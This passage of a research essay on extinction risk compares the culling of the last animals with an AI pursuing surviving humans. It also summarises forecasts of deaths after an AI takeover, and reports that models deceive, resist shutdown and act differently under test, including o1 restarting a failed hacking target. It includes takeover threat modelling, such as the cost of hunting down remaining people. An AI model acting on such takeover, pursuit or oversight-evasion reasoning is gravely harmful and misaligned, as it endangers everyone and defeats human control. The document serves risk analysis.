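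If the price rises to $1,000, hunting stays profitable until only ten animals are left. Courchamp and colleagues found that collectors often pay more for rarer animals, so the price can rise faster than the cost of finding them, in which case hunting continues until none remain. An AI that wanted everyone dead would be like a collector willing to pay any price for the last specimen.

This may have happened to the great auk, a flightless seabird that once numbered in the millions around the North Atlantic. After hunters had killed most of them for meat, eggs and feathers, collectors began to want the rest. Hunters killed the last reliably recorded breeding pair for a museum collection in 1844. *When dates disagree* (2026) estimates from later sightings that a few birds may have survived until about 1860 in the north-west Atlantic.

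*Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* (Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2019) simulated how much hunting the great auk could survive. The species survived when hunters took 9% of the original population every year. When they took 10.5%, along with 5% of the eggs, it died out within 350 years in every simulation. A pursuer therefore doesn't have to kill quickly, as long as it keeps killing slightly more people than births replace. Human populations grow more slowly than the simulated auks could, so a much lower rate of killing would be enough to wipe them out.

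Hunted populations can also die out because too few members remain. The passenger pigeon fell from about four billion birds to none in roughly a century. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, a cancer paper that uses the bird as a comparison, attributes its final disappearance to the break-up of its flocks, because small flocks were worse at avoiding predators and finding food. Scattered human groups might struggle too, as the Neanderthal simulations suggest, although people can store food and look for one another.

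### What it costs to remove the last animals

Conservationists do set out to kill every animal of a harmful species on an island, so their campaigns are closer to deliberate pursuit. One of the largest removed goats from the Galápagos Islands. Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011) report in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* that hunters on Santiago killed 79,579 goats in four and a half years, for $6.1 million. The last 1,000 goats were 1.3% of the total but took about a third of the money and time. They cost $2,000 each, compared with about $52 for each of the others, and the very last cost more than $10,000 each.

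The Nature Conservancy's *Recovery* (2019) describes the last 5% of goats as being as difficult to eliminate as the first 95%. To find them, the team released 213 "Judas goats" with radio collars. Goats like company, so each Judas goat would look for others, and hunters could follow its signal and shoot the goats around it.

On Isabela, the largest island, hunters in helicopters shot 55,657 goats, 89% of the campaign's total. The team then released more than 700 Judas goats and checked on them 5,470 times in 465 days. On these trips, hunters shot 3,439 wild goats found with the Judas goats and another 1,085 elsewhere. National Geographic credits the method with taking the island from 90% to 99% free of goats. The last wild goat in the north died in December 2005. The whole campaign cost $4.1 million.

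A few goats survived in southern Isabela, beyond a strip of lava more than 10 km long. The planners had put off clearing the south because it contained a small town and several other invasive species. The park later spent $318,000 to remove 50 goats and 125 donkeys there, but Carrion and colleagues report that some goats still remained. On Pinta, another island in the group, officials declared the goats gone in 1985 and again in 1990, and were wrong both times. A pursuer therefore has to keep searching after its targets seem to be gone.

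Fischer, Snow and colleagues (2020), in *Factors and costs associated with removal of a newly established population*, found an even steeper rise with 376 wild pigs in Illinois. Removing the first 99% took an average of 6.8 hours and $50 per pig. Removing the last 1%, about four pigs, took 122.8 hours per pig and cost 84 times as much per pig. At those rates, the last four cost almost as much in total as the first 372.

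The cost alone would not stop an AI that controlled a large economy. The Isabela campaign cost about $9 per hectare and the Santiago campaign $110. At those rates, clearing all the world's land would cost between $130 billion and $1.6 trillion, less than governments spend on their armed forces in a year.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

That estimate assumes that people would be no harder to hunt than goats. Unlike goats, people could understand radio collars, move into mines, warn other groups and shoot down helicopters. They could also learn from each attack and change how they hid. The Earth's land area is about 250,000 times that of Santiago, and the sea offers more places to hide.

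The goat hunters also relied on a working country for pilots, fuel and spare parts. An AI that had just destroyed civilisation would have to produce all of these itself.

Some differences between people and goats would help the pursuer. People reproduce more slowly, and most need fires, crops or machinery, which are easier to see from above than a grazing goat. Like goats, they also look for company, so one careless traveller could lead the pursuer to a hidden group. Killing everyone would also be permanent because nobody could bring humans back, whereas fishermen and others returned goats to cleared islands in the Galápagos at least nine times.

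Human hunters have not always driven their prey to extinction, and many of the species that did die out lived on a single island and had never met a human before. The guanaco, a relative of the llama, was probably the most heavily hunted large animal in ancient South America, yet it survived (*Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points*). Large animals in Africa, which had evolved alongside humans, fared better than those elsewhere. Humans are as widespread as any hunted species but have never faced a pursuer more capable than themselves, so it is unclear whether they more closely resemble the species that died out or those that survived.

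### Which capabilities AI has in late 2026

Of RAND's four requirements, the ability to deceive is the one current AI comes closest to meeting. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication among the warning signs researchers have seen in advanced models. It adds that models may behave differently when tested, so evaluations could miss some of this behaviour. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that by September 2026 some AI agents had acted maliciously on their own in ways that people did not understand.

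That is still far from hiding a plan to kill everyone. Axios reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts, judged current systems unable to cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report predates the models released in late 2026, so it may understate some of these abilities.

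No widely used AI shows any sign of having human extinction as a goal. Axios reports that experts broadly agree that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT are not plotting to end the world. But the requirement that an AI have this goal may be the easiest to meet, because a person who wanted everyone dead could give it that goal, as the terrorists do in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

An AI's control over physical systems depends on what people connect to it as well as on how capable it is. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In a crisis exercise, RAND imagined AI agents in control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Neither shows that an AI could do this now. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a high score on a reasoning test does not show that a system can carry out a long plan in the real world. They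 also caution that people may give a system wide permissions even though it performs poorly.

AI is furthest from being able to survive without people. Human workers still mine the metals, build the chip factories and repair the power lines that it depends on, and no fleet of robots can yet do all of this. While that remains true, an AI that killed nearly everyone would soon lose the electricity it needed to look for the survivors.

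## Whether an AI that had taken over would kill everyone

If misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, no human could stop them from killing the last survivors, but they might have no reason to. Estimates of the chance of extinction after an AI takeover range from about a quarter to near certainty. These estimates are all personal judgements, because no takeover has happened and nobody can measure what goals such systems would have.

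### Three ways people could die

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives a step-by-step estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He counts humanity as extinct if a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. Someone who agreed to become an "upload", a digital copy of their brain running on a computer, would still count as alive, so humanity could avoid extinction by his definition even if no biological humans remained.

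The takeover itself could kill many people. Mass killing might help the AIs win power or keep it, especially if they were too weak to be sure of winning without it. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. But AIs that still needed human allies would have a reason to spare people.

Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion is the largest extinction risk. AIs that wanted more computers, robots or spacecraft would build mines, factories and power stations, and use those to build more. They might consume the biosphere for energy and materials, or release enough waste heat to boil the oceans. People would die well before the oceans boiled, and the AIs would not have to pursue anyone.

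AIs might also want people dead. Humans feature so heavily in AIs' training that they could develop strange preferences about us. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific goals.

| Route | Chance that many people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Active wish to kill | 8% | 4% |
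| The takeover itself | No single figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction |

If these routes were independent, the chance that at least one caused extinction would be:

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

Greenblatt's own total is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is then:

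0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51%

### What it would cost to spare humans

Greenblatt thinks expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive. He puts the risk at only 15% because he believes even a very weak motive would usually be enough to save us.

The main drawback of sparing people would be delay. The AIs would have to move everyone into shelters before the surface became deadly, and he thinks this would probably take less than a month. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on the LessWrong forum, he adds that leaving the Earth habitable and expanding in space instead would delay the AIs by less than three years, and probably less than one.

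An AI that wants to spread through the universe would lose a little by waiting, because distant galaxies are moving away and some pass out of reach every year. If, to take a round figure, everything now within reach slipped away evenly over ten billion years, a year's delay would lose one part in ten billion, and a month's delay one part in 120 billion. Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce them by a trillionth.

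In a 2023 reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, similarly estimated that keeping humans alive would take between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on goals they care little about.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The chance that a small motive exists and works is therefore:

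0.85 × 0.80 = 68%

He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, one to which the AIs would devote more than a thousandth of their resources. This cuts the chance of failure to about 15% and raises his overall estimate to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so his final estimate is about a 75% chance that expansion does not kill a large share of humanity.

### When a small motive would fail

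An AI with only a weak wish to spare people might be too impatient to wait if a month's delay made it lose more than a millionth of everything it valued. But an impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to make a deal with humans.

Competition between AIs could be more dangerous. An AI that paused while its rivals kept building might lose most of its own share of resources, even though a month's delay would barely reduce the total that all of them could reach. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

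An AI might also never get round to saving anyone. People and organisations often neglect their smallest priorities, even when they would take little effort, though an AI already running a vast industrial project might find such priorities easier to act on.

A motive to spare humans, even one strong enough to make an AI delay its expansion, would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for humanity would still kill billions of people if that made it noticeably more likely to succeed.

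### Where a motive might come from

An AI that had taken over might spare us because training had given it some concern for people, or because somebody else might reward it for sparing us. Greenblatt suggests that the reward might come from aliens it met later. He also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AIs might simulate AIs that believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that spared their creators. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a reason to spare us.

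*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends this idea and traces it to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. Soares has argued that the idea will not save us. Greenblatt later estimated that trade accounts for about 60% of the chance that the AIs would have a slight motive to spare humans, and the AIs' own preferences for the other 40%.

All this relies on beings nobody has observed. A reader who replied to the Redwood Research post accepted the basic argument but put the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10% to 15%. With 12.5% in place of 85%, Greenblatt's calculation gives 0.125 × 0.80, or 10%, so expansion would probably kill nearly everyone. Much of the gap between his estimate and a very pessimistic one therefore comes from a single number with almost no evidence behind it.

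### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, do not expect an AI that had taken over to have a motive for keeping people alive. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", because the AI would consume the Earth for resources. They add that the book's title does not mean they are completely certain.

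An AI could kill everyone without hating anyone. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he explains that living matter contains energy an AI could use to start expanding sooner. Later it might surround the sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. People might also build a rival superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and he thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that such a civilisation could assign several AI guards to every human using almost none of its resources.

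Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) gives two reasons why an AI might keep expanding, though it is not obvious that one would. He expects companies to train their models to be persistent, because a model that gives up easily cannot solve hard problems. He cites a hacking test in which the target failed to start and OpenAI's o1 found a way to restart it and get the answer from it. He also argues that if one company built an easygoing AI, that company or another would soon build a more ambitious one.

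Yudkowsky also answers the argument that an AI would need to give up very little to spare humans. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose less than a billionth of its energy. Yudkowsky points out that the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and that Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Greenblatt and Christiano agree that an AI would need some other reason to spare humans, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about how likely it is to have one.

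In a follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about us even a tiny amount would spare us. But he thinks a tiny amount of caring would be as hard to create as full caring, just as someone would still have to write all of Windows 11 for a computer that ran it only occasionally.

He and Soares also don't expect AIs to acquire this concern by chance. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* suggests that picking up preferences from every idea one meets may be a human quirk. Even an AI that cared about "free people getting what they want" would have other preferences that could distort the result. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause the most suffering if they could, and an AI might likewise alter humans to suit its tastes. It might also hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or grant people's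 wishes even when someone wished for humanity's destruction.

Humanity goes extinct in only some of these outcomes. People who had to live by the values of the 2020s, for example, would still be alive. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that slight caring would not give humanity a good future than that nobody would survive. Soares wrote in 2023 that he could not rule out with high confidence a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on a computer built from an asteroid. He had not thought much about such cases because he cared far more about losing the rest of the universe.

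### Two meanings of caring slightly

Some of Greenblatt's readers thought he misunderstood what a slight preference would do. One gave the example of somebody who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If the prices are the same, this person buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still choose an extra galaxy over humanity every time.

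Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an AI sets aside a small share of its resources no matter how much else it could do with them. He thinks even people who try to maximise total welfare would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that humans evolved to live with one another, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how an AI would behave. Present-day AIs learn from human writing, which makes some shared values more plausible but does not show which kind of caring they would have.

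After this discussion, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 35% that AIs would care enough by themselves to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on us. He also became more pessimistic about expansion, giving a 35% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity. He gave a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. If the 25% figure also refers to expansion alone, and the risks from the other routes stay the same, the total chance of extinction rises to about 32%.

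His estimates had changed before. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people if they took over. He expected extinction in two-thirds of those cases, which made the chance of extinction after a takeover 33%. He later lowered the 50% to 20%, which would make the chance of extinction about 13% if the two-thirds stayed the same.

### Levin's case for few deaths or nearly total death

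In 2026 Levin argued that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. His first reason is that humans would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, people would resist desperately and either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also finds it hard to imagine an AI that cared enough about people to take power without killing them but did not mind killing billions afterwards.

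He also expects deaths to rise steeply once humanity's defences fail. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they have too many patients, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.

His third reason is that few combinations of power and intention would lead an AI to kill about half of humanity. He compares this with air crashes. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a middling share. He expects a superintelligence to end up with far more power to kill than it would need.

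Finally, the AI might not be rational. Levin says that when today's models defy people, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a psychotic or malicious persona. An AI in such a state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, whatever Greenblatt's calculations imply about the resources needed to spare us.

| Outcome | Levin's estimate, whether or not AI takes over |
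|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| A superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| It kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

Levin's only figure that assumes a takeover is that about 89% of people would die on average. We can reproduce it by treating the first two outcomes as takeovers and supposing that half of humanity dies in the second:

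(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 89%

On this reading, the first outcome has a 78% chance given a takeover. The chance of extinction must be lower, because that outcome includes people kept alive in a zoo. This reading also implies that Levin thinks a takeover would almost certainly cause many deaths.

The comparison with air crashes is weak, because passengers are all in the same cabin when it crashes, while humanity is spread across the world. After 1492 the Americas lost about 90% of their people, but millions survived. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, at least for an AI that has only just won, because survivors might still threaten it and so give it a reason to keep killing. Christiano thinks a more advanced AI civilisation could make itself almost completely safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. It could then stop killing, and a world that had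 lost half its people might be stable.

Greenblatt notes that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of the population. But coup leaders need people to govern and work for them, and an AI with enough robots would not. He also guesses that a large nuclear war, which an AI might start to gain power, would kill less than a quarter of humanity. If Xia and colleagues are right about the famine that would follow, Greenblatt's expected death toll may be too low, but his estimate of the chance of extinction need not change much, because many people would still have food.

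### Takeover without mass death

Christiano treats takeover and the death of most people as separate events. In 2023 he gave a 22% chance that AI would take over, and an 11% chance that it would both take over and kill most people within ten years of making human labour obsolete. He expected nearly all the takeover risk to fall in those ten years, so on his estimates about half of takeovers would kill most people in that period. By "most" he meant more than half, so the chance of extinction should be lower.

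Christiano gave a further 9% chance that most people would die in those ten years for other reasons, such as more destructive wars. An estimate of AI's total extinction risk would have to count such deaths separately from deaths caused by a takeover. He warned that his numbers were very imprecise, and that he might answer 33% on one day and 66% on another.

### How this changes the chance of extinction

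Suppose everyone agreed that AI had a 10% chance of taking over this century (an invented figure). They could still disagree widely about extinction:

| View | Chance of extinction given takeover | Chance of extinction through takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's original estimate | 25% | 2.5% |
| Levin's figures, counting a zoo as extinction | 78% | 7.8% |
| Near certainty, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect (95% is invented) | 95% | 9.5% |

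The chance of takeover is the same in each row. If permanently losing control would destroy most of humanity's potential, the chance of existential catastrophe through takeover is also the same. Greenblatt therefore thinks moderate disagreement about the death toll should not change what most people do about AI.

In a ranking that counts only extinction, the disagreement changes AI's risk almost fourfold. That would hardly affect its position relative to asteroids and comets. Ord gives them a 1 in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. If an AI takeover had a 25% chance of killing everyone, as Greenblatt originally estimated, AI's extinction risk would be lower than 1 in a million only if the chance of a takeover were less than 1 in 250,000.

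## How forecasters rank the hazards for catastrophe and for extinction

Greenblatt, Levin and Christiano each gave a personal estimate for AI alone, but comparing AI with other hazards requires estimates from people who considered several hazards under the same definitions. The largest exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was more likely to kill everyone.

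### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The other 80 were experts, some on a single hazard such as AI or nuclear war and others on existential risk in general.

A hazard counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years (about 820 million people today), and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The extinction forecasts therefore include some outcomes in which humanity recovers.

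Matt Clancy (2023) describes the tournament's four stages in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, discussed their forecasts and revised them. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of argument. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise their own forecasts again. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

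The institute could reward accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, but participants could not wait until 2100 for a prize or collect one after human extinction. For later dates, participants therefore also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and the institute rewarded those who came closest. The organisers called this reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

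Pathogens were an exception because the institute's funders worried that a long discussion of how disease could kill everyone might produce dangerous ideas. Participants gave these forecasts only in surveys before and after the tournament, without discussing them or explaining their reasons. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 73 superforecasters but only seven experts on biological risk answered the final survey.

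### How the order changes

The table shows median forecasts for the period up to 2100. Most come from Williams and from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts in each row specialize in that hazard. The expert totals come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Hazard | Catastrophe (superforecasters) | Extinction (superforecasters) | Catastrophe (experts) | Extinction (experts) |
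|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | Not given | Not given |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Hadshar calls the fivefold difference "roughly an order of magnitude", which overstates it.

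Two other pairs of hazards switch order between the catastrophe and extinction rankings. The superforecasters considered natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe, but less than a fifth as likely to cause extinction. They ranked asteroids, eruptions and other natural hazards last for catastrophe, far below natural pathogens, but above natural pathogens for extinction.

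The ranking also depends on the date. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2030 at 0.001%, ten times their figure for AI. By 2050, they ranked AI higher, at 0.03% against 0.01% for nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons already exist, whereas most participants were thinking of AI systems that nobody had yet built.

Among the experts, AI ranked first for both catastrophe and extinction, while nuclear weapons ranked above engineered pathogens for catastrophe but below them for extinction. The comparison between nuclear weapons and pathogens uses median estimates from 13 nuclear specialists and seven biology specialists, with each group judging its own subject. Williams reports that when the institute pooled all the experts, they rated pathogens below both AI and nuclear weapons for extinction.

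Ord also puts AI first, with a 10% chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, but he considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Part of the gap may arise because Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. But Xia's famine estimates suggest that nuclear war is less likely than engineered pathogens to cause extinction, so Ord's order seems more plausible than the superforecasters'.

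The table has no figures for man-made warming, vacuum decay or self-replicating machines.

### The implied chance of extinction given the catastrophe

Dividing each extinction forecast by the matching catastrophe forecast gives a rough value for the second factor in the formula for extinction risk. For the superforecasters and AI, the result is:

0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18%

| Hazard | Superforecasters | Experts |
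|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Other natural hazards | 8.6% | Not given |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.3% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.18% | 1.2% |

By the superforecasters' figures, an AI catastrophe is about half as likely as a nuclear one but almost ten times as likely to end in extinction, so AI is the greater extinction risk. Their 18% chance that an AI catastrophe ends in extinction is a little below Greenblatt's 25%, but his figure assumes an AI takeover, while the tournament counted any AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, including those in which people kept control.

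The ratio for nuclear weapons looks too high, at about 185 times the top of Oman's range for the largest war (1 in 10,000). The superforecasters may have been thinking of further disasters after the war, or may have been reluctant to write down such a tiny number. Their forecast for natural hazards is easier to reconcile with other evidence. A 0.0043% chance by 2100 is about 1 in 18,000 per century, which is below the limit of about 1 in 8,700 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method gives for the survival of the genus *Homo*.

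These ratios are only a rough guide, because the median forecaster for catastrophe and the median forecaster for extinction may be different people. Take three imaginary forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| B | 2% | 0.02% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |

The three forecasters' median forecasts are 2% for catastrophe and 0.1% for extinction. The ratio of these medians is 5%, but none of the forecasters believes that is the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Two of them put that chance at 1%, and the third puts it at 50%.

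The ratios also leave out slow extinctions that end after the 2100 deadline. If a disaster in 2095 killed a tenth of humanity and the last survivors died in 2150, it would count as a catastrophe by 2100 but not as an extinction.

### Clancy's figures for engineered pandemics

Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to estimate how often an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity would end in extinction. The estimate was 0.2% using the superforecasters' forecasts and 3.9% using the experts'. Both figures are far below the expert ratio in the table, partly because the table uses a 10% threshold. Clancy's lower threshold includes smaller pandemics, which are more common and less likely to kill everyone.

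The calculation assumes that nobody can yet engineer a pathogen capable of causing extinction, and that this changes in about 2037 or 2038. Clancy also removes futures in which AI transforms the economy or something else has already killed everyone, since an engineered pandemic could not then happen in a world like ours. This raises the experts' extinction forecast from 1% to 1.43% and barely changes the superforecasters'. Spreading the risk over the remaining years of the century gives a yearly chance of extinction, which Clancy divides by the yearly chance of a pandemic:

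Superforecasters: 0.00016% / 0.08% = 0.2%

Experts: 0.02286% / 0.58% ≈ 3.9%

The choice of starting date matters because a later start puts the same total risk into fewer years. But the two groups' answers differ by a factor of about 20, and no reasonable choice of date would eliminate that difference. Even on the experts' figures, about 24 out of 25 such pandemics would leave at least 5,000 people alive.

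### Why forecasters doubted that everyone would die

In their written explanations, the teams repeatedly mentioned people in remote places. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters noted that most nuclear targets lie in the Northern Hemisphere and that nobody would have much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. Some thought it would be hard to kill even 10% of humanity without hundreds of weapons or a severe nuclear winter, so they ruled out terrorists.

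The teams disagreed most about nuclear winter. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. A few suspected that some researchers had exaggerated the danger to promote arms control. The institute suggests this dispute may explain why the estimates of experts and superforecasters differed by only a factor of two for nuclear catastrophe but by more than a factor of seven for nuclear extinction.

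Forecasters made a similar argument about AI. In Hadshar's summary, one argument is that millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would gain little from the great effort of killing them. One team argued that either the roughly two million people living in the Sahara or the roughly 10,000 in uncontacted tribes would be enough to keep humanity above the threshold of 5,000. Another compared remote peoples to raccoons, which an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate.

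This reasoning does not cover an AI whose industrial expansion made the whole Earth uninhabitable. Some forecasters had such outcomes in mind, suggesting that AI systems might use up resources people need, cool the planet to suit their machines, or fight one another with humans caught in between. Others argued that an AI might attack first to avoid being shut down, and that it would need to succeed only once.

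Because of the restrictions on discussing pathogens, no team explained its forecasts for extinction by disease, but the teams did discuss pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity. Many started from a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a roughly 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was only 3.6%, mainly because they expected vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance to keep deaths down. For engineered pathogens, many doubted that a state would want a weapon it could not target.

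### Who took part, and how much they disagreed

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks more seriously than most people do, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement argued that the experts who stayed were probably more open than their colleagues to unusual ideas, including the idea that humanity might soon die out.

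Participants' effort also varied widely. Some later complained that few members of their team joined the discussion. One described a teammate who predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live, and others who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Taking the median limits the effect of such careless answers, as long as there are not too many.

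Seven of the 163 forecasts of extinction from AI were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters, as were ten of the 161 forecasts for nuclear weapons. These participants presumably meant that the chance was negligible, since nobody can rule out extinction completely. Even without the zeros, the forecasts varied far more than a median can show. Converted to a yearly risk, the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th percentile for AI and about 5,800 times for nuclear weapons.

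People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect how alarmed people are in general rather than what they know about each hazard. This affects the size of the forecasts more than their order, because someone who doubles every estimate still ranks the hazards the same way. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters' ranking more than their individual percentages. The reason is weaker for the experts' ranking, because different people supplied each row of their figures.

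### Anchoring and wording

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, may have affected the forecasts for AI. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median for extinction was 3%. The superforecasters had the same list and ended up far lower, so it did not determine everyone's answer. The list could also have kept some answers low. One participant, who gave AI a 22% chance of causing extinction, suspected that others were unwilling to go above the highest published estimates.

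The wording of a question can matter far more. When the institute asked members of the public for the total chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In another version, it asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and gave examples of very unlikely events, and the median was about a million times lower. Because both the format and the examples changed, the comparison does not show which caused the drop.

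An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement, expected the effect to be smaller in the tournament because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the effect was a factor of a million, so even if superforecasters were a thousand times less sensitive to wording than the public, asking for odds could still change their forecasts a thousandfold. Nobody had tested this on superforecasters when the results came out.

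The ranking would stay the same if the wording shifted every forecast by the same factor. But the wording might distort small probabilities more than large ones, and extinction forecasts are much smaller than catastrophe forecasts. Someone who thinks in whole percentages may answer 0.1% to mean "almost no chance", without considering whether the probability is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. That would make the implied chances of extinction given the catastrophe too high, especially for nuclear weapons and natural pathogens.

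### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than the public. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which supports using medians for the longer-range questions too.

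Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

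The most accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the results give little reason to prefer either group's extinction forecasts.

Reciprocal scoring points more clearly towards low risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median chance of extinction from AI was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Their median for an AI catastrophe was only slightly lower, at 1.82%, so the implied chance of extinction given a catastrophe is about 5%, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. However, Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss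 forecasts together, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the group more than skill at predicting events.

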